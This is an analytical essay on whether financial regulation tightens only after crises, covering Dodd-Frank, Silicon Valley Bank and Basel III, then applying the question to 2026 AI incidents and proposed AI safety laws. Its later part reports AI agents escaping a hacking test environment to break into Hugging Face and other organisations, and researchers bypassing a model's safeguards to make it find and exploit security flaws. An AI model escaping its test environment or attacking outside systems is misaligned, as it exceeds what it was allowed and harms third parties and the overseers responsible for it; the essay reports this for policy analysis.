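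Britain's Labour government announced a single financial regulator in May 1997, less than three weeks after winning a large majority. The Financial Services Authority replaced nine bodies, some of which the industry had run, and a law passed in 2000 let it fine anyone who manipulated markets. No banking crisis was under way, but scandals had discredited the old system. Regulators had closed the fraudulent bank BCCI in 1991, one trader had ruined Barings in 1995, and insurers had sold unsuitable pensions to many people. The election gave the system's critics the power to replace it.

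Of the six reforms, only the small change to American deposit insurance made rules stricter without a notable scandal or failure prompting it.

### Strict laws from quiet years

Some older American laws are better counterexamples. The strongest is the Bank Holding Company Act of 1956, which passed during one of the calmest decades in American banking. Transamerica, a holding company (a company that owns other companies), controlled banks in several western states along with insurers and other businesses. It ignored an order from federal regulators to stop buying banks, and the Federal Reserve then sued it under antitrust law and lost. Congress responded with the 1956 law, which restricted holding companies' purchases of banks across state lines and made them sell most of their nonbank businesses.

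The law had support that most strict laws lack, because independent bankers who feared a giant competitor joined liberals who distrusted concentrated economic power. The final version contained so many exemptions that President Eisenhower complained about them when he signed it.

Several other laws passed outside a crisis added restrictions. The Truth in Lending Act of 1968 required lenders to tell borrowers what a loan would cost. A 1966 law on Romano's list gave bank regulators more power to enforce their rules. A 1978 law limited what banks could lend to their own managers and directors, but it followed a scandal over such loans that had forced out President Carter's budget director, Bert Lance. The Federal Reserve's long-unused power to ban unfair mortgage lending also came from a law that Romano classes as unconnected with a crisis.

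Regulators can also tighten rules without waiting for Congress. Romano finds that the number of restrictive words in federal banking rules more than quadrupled between 1961 and 1976, a period with no banking crisis on her list and only one important banking law. That number grew by about 10 percent a year, nearly as fast as in the years around the 2008 crisis and about four times as fast as during the savings and loan crisis. Her regressions put these years below the long-run trend, and she concludes that crises matter more. But the regressions fit a straight line to accelerating growth, which tends to put the middle years below the line. This history makes it more plausible that bank supervisors, who also wrote Basel III, would have tightened some rules in a calm decade.

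Strict laws from quiet years tend to be narrow, perhaps partly because they need wide agreement. *The Crisis-Driven Politics of the Iron Law of Financial Regulation* reports that important banking laws from calm periods usually reach the House floor under rules that allow amendments, or by unanimous agreement. Crisis laws tend to pass under large, united majorities that can restrict amendments and do not need the other party's votes. Those Congresses also have more liberal members. This makes it hard to separate the effect of a crisis from the effect of the majority in office, as with Dodd-Frank and the 2008 election.

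Of the proposals that stalled before 2008, licensing for mortgage brokers and a stronger GSE regulator looked most like the laws that passed in calm years. Extra capital for the largest banks would have had the same natural supporters as the 1956 law. Compulsory clearing for swaps had no comparable supporters, because the large dealers dominated the market and no organised rival stood to gain. Even with the bankers' support, the 1956 law passed only after Congress had been considering bills on holding companies for about twenty years.

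## What did waiting for a crisis cost, and how long did the reforms last?

Supporters of the Bank Holding Company Act worked for about twenty years to pass it in calm times, while Congress passed Dodd-Frank less than two years after Lehman failed. Reform comes faster after a crisis, but the crisis is very expensive. If only the collapse could have produced reforms as large as Dodd-Frank and Basel III, the losses from it were part of the cost of those reforms. How much the public got in return depends on how good the reforms were and how long they lasted.

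### The cost of the crisis

Economists usually measure the cost of a financial crisis by lost output. They estimate how GDP would have grown without the crisis and add up the yearly gaps between that path and actual GDP. GAO's *Financial Regulatory Reform* (2013) reviewed such estimates for the 2008 crisis and found a range from a few trillion dollars to more than $10 trillion.

The range is wide mainly because economists disagree about whether an economy ever catches up after a crisis. For example, if a crisis makes a $13 trillion economy 5 percent smaller, and we ignore growth, the loss is $650 billion in the first year. If the gap closes steadily over ten years, the losses total a little over $3 trillion. If it never closes, and future losses are discounted at 5 percent a year, they are worth $13 trillion today.

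In January 2012 the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimated that GDP would fall a total of $5.7 trillion short of its potential, meaning what the economy could produce with most of its workers and capital in use, assuming the gap closed by 2018. This may be too low, because CBO also thought that financial crises reduce potential GDP itself. Economists at the International Monetary Fund (IMF) instead added up four years of shortfalls from trend and got 31 percent of a year's GDP, or roughly $4 trillion. The median for earlier banking crises around the world was 23 percent.

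| Loss | Estimate | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Output, CBO | $5.7 trillion by 2018 | Assumes a full recovery by 2018 |
| Output, IMF economists | 31% of a year's GDP | Stops after four years |
| Output, if the loss is permanent | Over $13 trillion | Relies on the pattern of earlier crises |
| Median family's net worth, 2007–2010 | $49,100, or nearly 39% | Starts from inflated house prices |
| Home equity, 2005–2011 | $9.1 trillion | Starts from inflated house prices |

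Adding the losses of wealth to the losses of output would overstate the cost of the crisis. Some of the wealth existed only because of the housing bubble, and share prices fell partly because investors expected lower output, which is already counted in the output estimates.

Unemployment stayed above 8 percent for more than three years, the longest such stretch since the Great Depression. In late 2012, more than 40 percent of the unemployed had been looking for work for over 27 weeks. Some of this damage lasts for decades. GAO cites a study that found that workers who lost their jobs in the 1982 recession earned 20 percent less than their peers 15 to 20 years later.

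The bank rescues were a small part of the crisis's cost, though they made people angrier than almost anything else in it. Banks repaid most of the money, and the $700 billion programme eventually cost taxpayers $31.1 billion, according to Lux and colleagues. That sum is about half a percent of CBO's estimate of lost output.

These totals overstate what waiting cost, because earlier reform would have prevented only some of the losses. A stronger GSE regulator in 2005 or the mortgage bill of 2007 would not have given Lehman more capital or made it less dependent on overnight loans. The housing bust would also have done some harm even without a panic. Still, even a small reduction in the risk of a crisis is valuable. If a reform would cut the yearly chance of a $10 trillion crisis from 4 percent to 3 percent, each year of delay costs $100 billion on average.

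### Are crisis laws bad laws?

Roberta Romano, the Yale professor who proposed the iron law, thinks laws passed in a crisis serve the public poorly. In *Regulating in the Dark and a Postscript Assessment of the Iron Law*, she argues that Congress acts before anyone knows what went wrong, so it turns to proposals that policy entrepreneurs wrote earlier for other problems. Congress also leaves much of the work to regulators. Dodd-Frank called for 400 sets of rules and 87 studies, and by its first anniversary the agencies had missed 104 deadlines. Romano suspects that legislators like this arrangement because they can take credit if the rules work and blame the agencies if they don't.

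Romano thinks the mistakes in a crisis law last because the veto points that make a law hard to pass also make it hard to repeal. In *Further Assessment of the Iron Law of Financial Regulation*, she calls the result a "one-way regulatory ratchet". She proposes a sunset clause, under which a crisis law would expire after five or six years unless Congress passed it again. A panel of independent experts would review the law against criteria written into it, such as whether banks had become safer and whether small businesses were paying more to borrow. If the committees did not act on the panel's recommendation, it would go to a vote of the full House and Senate.

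John Coffee, a law professor at Columbia University, thinks the usual problem is that reforms are too weak and do not last. In *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank* (2012), he argues, like Wall, that banks have an advantage in organising, which a crisis briefly offsets. He calls systemic risk a "political orphan" because even investors' usual representatives may side with the banks if they fear that stricter rules will reduce lending and jobs.

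After the crisis, the public loses interest but the banks stay organised. Coffee therefore expects regulators to write tentative rules and enforce them weakly, and Congress to cut the law back later. He calls this rise and fall the "Regulatory Sine Curve". On this view, a sunset clause would give the banks an opportunity when they were strongest. He also thinks such a clause is unnecessary, because rules that go too far tend to be trimmed fairly quickly.

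Romano replies that investors are better organised than Coffee thinks. Labour unions, public pension funds and lawyers who sue companies all lobby between crises, and businesses often disagree among themselves. She also argues that if regulators are so close to the banks that they gut good rules, Coffee cannot consistently rely on them to correct bad ones. She adds that a sunset review would at least take place in public.

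The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 is the best example for Romano's argument. Congress took the 1991 banking law's requirement that auditors vouch for a bank's internal controls and applied it to public companies of every size, without studying what it would cost small ones. Congress did not exempt the smallest companies until eight years later, in Dodd-Frank, which was also a response to a crisis.

Romano's criticisms of Dodd-Frank are more mixed. The clearing requirement for swaps was an old idea that the CFTC had asked about twelve years earlier. That would be a fault only if the idea did not fit, and it suited the problem at AIG well. Romano does point out that the way collateral is handled in clearing can create new risks for pension funds, which Congress seems not to have foreseen. She also complains that the Act left out Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. But Congress had been fighting over the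 two firms for years, so the omission probably had more to do with disagreement than with haste.

Basel II is the strongest evidence against blaming haste for bad financial rules. Supervisors spent almost six years on it without a crisis, and it would have lowered capital requirements just before the collapse. Romano accepts that the experts did no better than Congress. She concludes that finance changes too fast for anyone to regulate it confidently, which is a reason to review all financial rules, including those written in calm years.

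A sunset clause would also have required Dodd-Frank's supporters to win votes to renew it, instead of requiring its opponents to win votes to repeal it. With a five-year limit, the Act would have expired in July 2015 unless Congress renewed it. By then Republicans controlled both chambers, and nearly all of them had opposed the Act in 2010. President Obama could have vetoed a repeal but not an expiry. Romano points out that Congress created the CFTC with an expiry date and has kept renewing it, and that states with sunset reviews rarely abolished a major agency. But the CFTC has powerful supporters on the agriculture committees. If Coffee is right about who cares about rules against systemic risk, those rules have no comparably powerful backers, so their supporters would have had to make substantial concessions to keep them.

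### Slow rules and the 2018 law

Regulators did not bring their detailed version of the Volcker rule into force until April 2014, nearly four years after Obama signed the Act. Coffee reported in 2012 that the requirements on executive pay had already been relaxed significantly. But *After Dodd-Frank* credits small advocacy groups with limiting the industry's influence. These groups worked on the rules for systemic risk as well as those for derivatives, so systemic risk apparently had some advocates.

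Republicans won the presidency and kept both chambers of Congress in 2016. The following year the House passed the Financial CHOICE Act, which would have undone much of Dodd-Frank, but the Senate did not pass it. The two parties then compromised on a narrower bill, the Economic Growth, Regulatory Relief, and Consumer Protection Act, which passed the Senate 67 to 31 and the House 258 to 159. President Trump signed it in May 2018. Seventeen members of the Senate Democratic caucus voted for it, whereas only three Republican senators had voted for Dodd-Frank.

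The 2018 law raised the threshold for automatic stricter supervision from $50 billion in assets to $250 billion. By Lux and colleagues' count, 25 of the 38 largest American banks got relief. The law also exempted most banks with less than $10 billion from the Volcker rule, but it left the rest of Dodd-Frank's framework in place.

Some of this was a reasonable correction, since a regional bank with $60 billion in assets is unlikely to bring down the financial system. But Congress set the new threshold at $250 billion, twice what Barney Frank had come to prefer. The Federal Reserve could still apply stricter rules to banks with between $100 billion and $250 billion in assets if it thought them necessary, but in 2019 it mostly chose lighter ones.

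Coffee (2018) saw these events as an example of his cycle. He dated the American turn towards deregulation from 2012, when Congress eased securities rules for smaller companies, and thought Europe was not going through the same reversal. This suggests that reforms erode at different speeds in different places, even after the same crisis.

### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank, which served technology companies and their investors, had about $209 billion in assets at the end of 2022. That was well above Dodd-Frank's original threshold and the one Frank preferred, but below the new one. The bank had put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds when interest rates were low. When rates rose in 2022, those bonds lost value because new bonds paid more. The bank could ignore the losses as long as it did not have to sell the bonds.

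On March 8, 2023, the bank announced that it had sold $21 billion of securities at a loss of $1.8 billion and needed new capital. More than 90 percent of its deposits were above the $250,000 insurance limit, so its customers had good reason to leave quickly. They withdrew $42 billion the next day, about a quarter of all its deposits, and regulators closed the bank on March 10. Signature Bank in New York, where Frank was a director, failed two days later. The government then used the systemic risk exception from the 1991 law to protect every depositor at both banks, but shareholders lost their money.

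People immediately blamed the 2018 law, and Lux and colleagues note that this reopened the debate over Dodd-Frank. The Federal Reserve's review, led by its vice chair for supervision, Michael Barr, put much of the blame on the bank's managers. It also found that supervisors had been slow to act on problems they had seen and that lighter rules had made their job harder. The older rules would have required the bank to meet the full liquidity standard, and the review estimated that it would have fallen short. Meeting the standard would have given the bank more assets it could sell easily. But the standard assumes thirty days of stress, and no bank is designed to withstand losing a quarter of its deposits in one day. The rollback probably made the failure more likely, but it is much harder to show that the old rules would have prevented it.

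Congress held hearings but passed no major law in response. Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Katie Porter, who had both argued for a consumer agency when they were law professors, introduced a bill to repeal the main parts of the 2018 rollback, but it never left committee. In June 2023 the Senate Banking Committee voted 21 to 2 for a bill that would have let regulators recover pay from executives of failed banks, but the full Senate did not vote on it.

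Regulators could act without Congress. The FDIC charged other banks, mainly large ones, about $16 billion to cover the cost of protecting uninsured depositors, as the 1991 law required. In July 2023 the banking agencies also proposed much stricter capital rules.

### The fight over the final Basel III rules

The Basel Committee had agreed on the last parts of Basel III in December 2017, but the United States had yet to adopt them. These rules limit how far banks can use their own models to lower their capital requirements. The agencies' 2023 plan would have applied them to banks with $100 billion or more in assets. It would also have made more banks count unrealised losses on some bonds against their capital, which addressed part of what had gone wrong at Silicon Valley Bank.

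The plan would have raised the capital requirements of the largest banks by about 20 percent. The banks campaigned against it and persuaded Republicans and dozens of Democrats in Congress to press the Federal Reserve to reconsider, according to Asharq Al-Awsat, a London-based newspaper. In September 2024 Barr offered to reduce the increase to about 9 percent, but the agencies never issued that version. Trump won the presidential election that November. Barr stepped down as vice chair early in 2025, saying he wanted to avoid a legal fight with the president, but stayed on the board.

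His successor, Michelle Bowman, took the opposite course. In March 2026 the three banking agencies withdrew the 2023 plan and issued new proposals that would reduce large banks' capital requirements by about 4.8 percent. R Street Institute's *Basel Capital Proposals Are Getting a Much-Needed Update* (2026) describes the change with approval. A bank that must now hold $100 billion in capital would have needed about $120 billion under the 2023 plan and would need about $95 billion under the new proposals.

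Barr voted against the proposals and warned that they would make the financial system riskier. The board's two other Democratic appointees, Lisa Cook and Philip Jefferson, voted for them but said they would judge the final rules separately. Their votes matter to the banks, which expect a rule with support from both parties to be harder for a later administration to reverse. Some large banks still want a lower surcharge for systemic importance. Bowman told Congress in June that the surcharge proposal was a compromise, because the industry's preferred formula would have cut capital more than some people were comfortable with.

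The new proposals would also tighten at least one rule. Banks currently hold no capital against credit lines they can cancel at any time, such as unused credit card limits. The proposals would require capital against 10 percent of such lines, because regulators doubt that banks would cancel them in a crisis. Banks reply that they might have to offer less credit, according to Portfolio's *Lazít a Fed* (2026).

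The rules were still not final on December 1, 2026, when Bowman told the House Financial Services Committee that she expected to finish them before the end of the year. Banks no longer expected large changes. The advocacy group Better Markets has sued, accusing Bowman of meeting secretly with the heads of large banks to shape the proposals. The Federal Reserve has asked the judge to dismiss the case as premature because the rules are still pending (Perera, 2026, *Fed Says Better Markets' Capital Rule Bias Suit Is Premature*).

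The Federal Reserve has also changed its stress tests, which estimate how much a bank would lose in a hypothetical recession and help set its capital requirement. Coffee thought stress testing might have been the most useful part of Dodd-Frank. *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios* (Campbell, 2026) reports that the board voted 6 to 1 on September 30, 2026, to invite public comment on the scenarios every year and to average each bank's results over two years. The Fed expects this to halve the yearly swings in requirements without changing the total much. Barr dissented again and said the test would lose credibility, according to TNOnline's *BC dos EUA encerra alterações para elevar transparência e responsabilidade de teste*. Letting banks study the test in advance is fairer to them but also makes it easier to prepare for. Banks with large trading businesses will now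 face two market shocks each year instead of one, and the worse result will count.

Since 2010, Coffee has been right about the direction of change and Romano partly right about how hard laws are to undo. Congress has cut back the supervision of mid-sized banks, and in July 2025 it nearly halved the maximum that the consumer bureau may draw from the Federal Reserve. Regulators currently designate no non-bank as systemically important. But Congress has not repealed Dodd-Frank, and a 5 percent cut in capital requirements would leave them far above their 2007 level, because Basel III more than doubled the minimum for common equity and added a buffer. The parts of the reforms that depended on regulators' continuing choices have generally been easier to weaken than the parts written into law.

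### Why the response to Silicon Valley Bank was small

Silicon Valley Bank's failure fits Birkland's definition of a potential focusing event better than the 2008 crisis does. The bank failed within two days, no American bank of its size had failed since 2008, and the harm fell on an identifiable group of technology companies. Most policymakers learned how serious the trouble was at about the same time as the public. Yet the failure led to far less reform than the 2008 crisis, which was slower and more confusing.

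The rescue is probably the main reason, since a successful rescue can remove much of the pressure to fix the problems that made it necessary. The government protected every depositor within days, so companies could pay their staff and the panic did not turn into a recession. There were few victims to testify to Congress and no long period of high unemployment to keep voters angry. Shareholders and some bondholders lost money, but hardly anyone thought they deserved public sympathy.

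Silicon Valley Bank's failure also left the most powerful opponents of stricter rules, the largest banks, with their money and reputations intact. These banks had needed rescuing in 2008, but in 2023 worried customers moved deposits to them, and JPMorgan Chase bought First Republic, another failed bank. In fighting the capital plan, they could also argue that much of it had little to do with Silicon Valley Bank, because the plan had been designed years earlier and dealt largely with trading and other risks at much bigger firms. Regulators had used the failure to advance an existing proposal, as Kingdon would have predicted, but its poor fit with the bank's problems made it easier to attack.

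Democrats also had large majorities in both chambers of Congress in 2009, while in 2023 Republicans held the House and Democrats had only a narrow majority in the Senate. Democrats could cite the review of the bank's failure to blame the 2018 law, and Republicans could cite it to blame supervisors who had seen the bank's problems but not forced it to fix them. Seventeen members of the Senate Democratic caucus had voted for the 2018 law, and those still in the Senate would have had to admit a mistake to reverse it.

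Bowman has since made supervision the centre of her own response. In October 2026 she gave a speech on modernising it after Silicon Valley Bank's failure. Capital's *Fed, banka sermayesi kurallarını yakında nihai hale getirmeyi planlıyor* reports that in December she told the House committee about an independent review of the failure and a reorganisation of the Fed's supervisors, and said she expected to finish the new capital rules shortly.

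## What have the AI incidents of 2026 changed in law?

Congress has so far responded to the AI incidents of 2026 much as it did to Silicon Valley Bank's failure. The incidents alarmed people in both parties, but by early December 2026 Congress had passed none of the safety requirements that members had proposed for the most advanced AI models. However, the most serious incident had been public for less than five months, and Congress had not passed any financial reform within five months of Lehman's bankruptcy either.

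### The intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026 AI agents, programs that pursue a task without constant human direction, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. The agents belonged to OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and had escaped from a test environment where OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Hugging Face reported the attack on July 16, and OpenAI acknowledged its role a few days later. On July 30 another leading developer, Anthropic, disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests, Anadolu Agency reported. Meta has also disclosed incidents, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails*.

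The intrusion fits Birkland's definition of a potential focusing event fairly well. It was sudden and unusual, it showed that much greater harm was possible, and most policymakers learned of it when the public did. But the damage fell mainly on a few technology companies. As with Silicon Valley Bank, there were few victims whose stories could keep voters angry.

### AI laws passed without a disaster

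Before OpenAI acknowledged its role, legislators had adopted four important AI laws: the European Union's AI Act, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. None followed a disaster caused by AI.

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, more than a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The Commission wanted to protect people's safety and rights, and to stop member countries from writing conflicting rules. ChatGPT's popularity then drew attention to AI much as a disaster might have. Legislators expanded the rules for general-purpose models, and the EU adopted the Act in 2024.

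In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down completely. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it and asked a group of experts for advice. In a 2025 report, they recommended more transparency and a system for reporting incidents. State senator Scott Wiener, who had written SB 1047, then sponsored SB 53, a narrower bill along those lines. Anthropic endorsed it, and Newsom signed it that September. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law.

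Tam's *United States* reports that large developers in California have had to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents since January 2026, that the RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, and that annual independent audits begin in Illinois in 2028. The Illinois bill had passed by early June 2026, when Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* described the previous few weeks as unusually active for AI safety policy.

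The state laws are evidence against the idea that AI regulation has to wait for a warning shot. People had warned of future harm, a few legislators kept reintroducing their proposals, and at least one major developer was willing to accept modest rules. But like the banking laws from calm years, these laws are fairly narrow. SB 53 mostly requires companies to publish and follow their own safety plans. Wiener got a law passed only after dropping SB 1047's broader requirements, including the shutdown capability that members of Congress proposed again in 2026.

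The federal government had also acted before the intrusion, without a new law. On June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to restrict foreigners' access to two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic said Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to find security flaws and show how to exploit them. Because Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality, it cut off everyone. The department lifted the restriction on June 30, and access returned the next day, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*.

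A report of a weakness was therefore enough to take two leading models offline for nearly three weeks. The Federal Reserve, by contrast, left its power over abusive mortgages unused for years. But export law was poorly suited to dangerous models, because Congress wrote it to control what foreigners can obtain, and such a model could also cause harm when Americans use it.

### Two bills that predate the disclosures

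Two House bills appeared within days of OpenAI's admission, and their sponsors presented them as responses to it. Both had been under way beforehand.

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on July 23. They said in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) that it addressed the problems behind both the OpenAI intrusion and the awkward use of export law against Anthropic. But the text of the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) is timestamped July 13, three days before Hugging Face reported the intrusion. The intrusion therefore cannot have prompted that draft, though the June export restriction may have.

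The bill would require large AI companies to keep the ability to shut down their most powerful models. After a "covered incident", the Department of Homeland Security could order a company to slow, limit or shut down a model, and could fine the company up to $20 million a day for disobeying. Covered incidents include a model interfering with its own shutdown, and unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or does $100 million of economic damage.

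The early drafting may explain why the bill covers the intrusion poorly. Its definition of a covered incident excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test. The bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, which the agents had left, so a lawyer could argue that the red-teaming exclusion does not apply. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", so OpenAI could plausibly argue that the government had no power to issue an order. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads an advocacy group that supports the bill, evidently did not consider the intrusion such a crisis that it forced the issue, since he praised the sponsors for acting "before a crisis forces the question".

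The second bill, the FRONTIER Act, began as part of a 269-page draft that Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published on June 4 (Hendrix, 2026, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*). Lawyers noticed that the draft's rules for advanced models appeared to draw on the laws of California, New York and Illinois. OpenAI had published its own blueprint for a federal law two days before the draft, and a day after a White House order on AI security (Khan, 2026, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*). Obernolte and Trahan's FRONTIER Act went to committee on July 23.

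The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office sets out the bill's requirements. Large developers would have to publish safety frameworks, undergo yearly audits and report serious incidents. The very largest would also have to hire outside evaluators licensed by the Commerce Department, who could see their internal records at any time. Commerce could suspend a model that posed an imminent risk of at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of property damage. This power would cover models used only within a company, which matters because one of the models in the Hugging Face attack had not been released.

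One sponsor, the Indiana Republican Erin Houchin, argued for the bill by citing the intrusion, which she called "exactly the kind of incident that shouldn't stay behind closed doors" in the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Trahan, Obernolte Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*. The bill counts "loss of control" as a critical safety incident, so it would probably have required OpenAI to report the intrusion. But another sponsor, the California Democrat Scott Peters, credited the changes since June to advice from researchers and advocacy groups. In Kingdon's terms, the policy stream already contained workable federal proposals, many developed in the states, and the intrusion supplied a problem to attach them to.

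### How the Senate talks stalled

The incidents had more effect on how urgently members of Congress wanted to legislate. On August 6 Lieu said his bill had to pass that year because AI models were already hacking other companies. In September Republican senator Josh Hawley began investigating the OpenAI intrusion.

In mid-September, seven Democrats and three Republicans in the House asked their leaders to take up AI legislation immediately. They wrote that Congress could respond to "these warning shots before true catastrophes occur", and complained that OpenAI had not known about its models' attack for roughly a week. Obernolte, Trahan and Lieu all signed, which was a small change because in June Lieu and his fellow leaders of a Democratic commission on AI had said that the Obernolte–Trahan draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue". The incidents had led them to agree that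 Congress should act soon, but the letter did not commit them to one bill.

At the same time, senators seemed close to a bill. Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, reported on September 10 that members of both parties might introduce one the following week. By September 16, Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, thought the chance to act before the November elections had essentially gone. John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, planned to ask the Senate to pass a simpler bill by unanimous consent, which any senator can block. His version would have left the kill switch under the companies' control. He said passing a broader AI bill before the elections "would be impossible".

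On September 29 Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, and Amy Klobuchar, the Democrat negotiating with him, said their AI safety talks had stalled. Cruz said that because they had no agreement, his committee could not consider a bill until the "lame duck" session between the elections and the new Congress (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

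The talks went from momentum to standstill in less than three weeks. Public attention had not faded, but the two sides disagreed about the bill and Congress was about to leave for the campaign. House Speaker Mike Johnson cancelled a day of votes so that members could go early. President Trump called fears about AI a "hoax", and Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) cited his opposition to regulation as a reason consensus was elusive. In Kingdon's terms, Congress had a recognised problem and several solutions, but the politics were unfavourable.

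One of the hardest disagreements was over whether federal law should override state law. The FRONTIER Act would have stopped states from imposing their own rules on audits, incident reports and disclosure of catastrophic risks, and its summary lists the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. Developers would have had a single set of rules. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups cited the summer's incidents in a September letter to Senate leaders. They asked for binding federal standards, but also asked Congress not to replace strong state laws with weaker federal ones.

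After Long-Term Capital Management nearly collapsed, Congress blocked new rules for swaps. An AI law prompted by the incidents could likewise leave developers with fewer duties than they have now if it replaced state laws with weaker rules.

### The voluntary accord

On the day Cruz and Klobuchar described their talks as stalled, the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an AI safety accord with Trump at the White House. The accord creates no legal duty. It relies largely on voluntary measures, such as safety assessments by internal and external auditors, according to WPXI's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*.

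The incidents probably helped bring the accord about, since executives spent September publicly discussing whether AI was advancing too fast. But the incidents do not explain why the accord was voluntary. The administration had preferred voluntary arrangements all along, and the companies may have preferred them to a law whose terms were not yet settled.

Companies also tried to influence any law that might follow. In October Anthropic confirmed that it was circulating a draft bill, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. The draft would let a federal judge suspend a model at the Commerce Department's request, only if the model posed an imminent risk of very large harm. It would bar other federal bodies from suspending models and override certain state laws. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty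 reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Anthropic had an obvious reason to favor a single, narrow procedure supervised by a judge, since it had lost access to its best models in June because of an order under export law.

### What the elections changed

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) gives them at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and 56 Senate seats to 44. In one exit poll, 56 percent of voters said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress.

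That figure does not show that voters were reacting to the incidents. The question combined AI with data centres, which many people blame for higher electricity bills. Voters also approved more than 40 local and state measures to restrict data centres, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026) lists job losses, utility bills and children's use of chatbots as the AI issues candidates campaigned on. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, thinks AI was perhaps the fourth or fifth most important reason for the result. A president's party usually loses seats in midterm elections anyway.

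The public also wanted more regulation before July. In a survey earlier in 2026, 65 percent of Americans said the government had done too little to regulate AI. In September, after the incidents, 64 percent told another pollster that AI was developing too fast. The two polls used different questions, so we cannot tell from them whether the incidents changed many minds.

If Congress passes an AI law in 2027, the 2026 election will make it harder to tell whether the AI incidents caused it, as the 2008 election did for the financial crisis and Dodd-Frank. But the financial panic probably changed some votes in 2008, and there is less reason to think that the Hugging Face intrusion changed many in 2026.

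The AI-related measures that moved fastest after the election concerned electricity costs and chip exports, and had little to do with agents escaping from tests. On November 9 the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill on energy permits that would also protect households from the electricity costs of data centres. After a scandal involving the chipmaker Nvidia and China, leaders of both parties in the House supported adding limits on chip exports to the annual defence bill. Electricity bills affect voters directly and both parties distrust China, but neither of these builds support for a rule on internal testing.

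### Plans for the new Congress

On November 19, three House members, Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy, published an outline of a new bill, the SAFE AI Act. According to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), the bill would require safety frameworks and incident reports, impose fines for violations, and create an emergency power to stop dangerous models. States could adopt stronger protections. Jacobs and Beyer both cited the incidents. The bill's full text had yet to appear.

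Trahan is also rewriting the FRONTIER Act. Her new version would expand incident reporting and override only state laws that are weaker than the federal one. It would also add audits for "recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems help to build their successors with little human involvement. Obernolte has not agreed to the changes. Wider reporting is a plausible response to the incidents, but the change on state law probably has more to do with the election, because Democrats had resisted overriding state laws and now need fewer Republican votes.

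Other proposals go much further. In September Bernie Sanders, an independent senator, and Greg Casar, a House Democrat, introduced a bill to ban AI "superintelligence". Pramila Jayapal, another House Democrat, wants AI companies to obtain federal charters under a licensing system modelled on the oversight of national banks, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). On November 30 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined legislation that would require risk assessments and possibly a waiting period before companies use a powerful new model to develop its successor. Casar replied that slowing down was not enough, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*.

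Democrats have not settled which committee should handle AI. WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly to regulate it* reports that Senator John Hickenlooper argued for a new select committee. Cruz said that taking AI away from existing committees "makes no sense", and some incoming House chairs have lobbied against a similar panel in the House. Similar arguments helped keep the SEC and the CFTC separate in 2010. The House also has a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, an informal group of more than two dozen members from both parties. The caucus cannot pass bills, but it plans to assess future AI incidents and advise colleagues on how to respond.

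The president can veto any bill Congress passes. With 56 senators, Democrats need four Republicans to end debate on a bill, and Wiblin thinks they could probably get them. Overriding a veto takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House if everyone votes, so Democrats would need at least 11 Republican senators and about 31 House Republicans. Dodd-Frank, which the president supported, got three Republican votes in each chamber.

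The table compares the timing of the main measures with the disclosures in July 2026.

| Measure | When it began | Could the July disclosures have prompted it? | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Proposed in 2021 | No | Adopted in 2024 |
| California's SB 53 | Signed in September 2025 | No | In effect since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Signed in December 2025 | No | Takes effect in January 2027 |
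| Illinois's SB 315 | Passed by early June 2026 | No | Audits begin in 2028 |
| Commerce restriction on Anthropic | June 12, 2026 | No | Lifted on June 30 |
| FRONTIER Act | Draft published on June 4, 2026 | Not the original draft | Not passed; Trahan is rewriting it |
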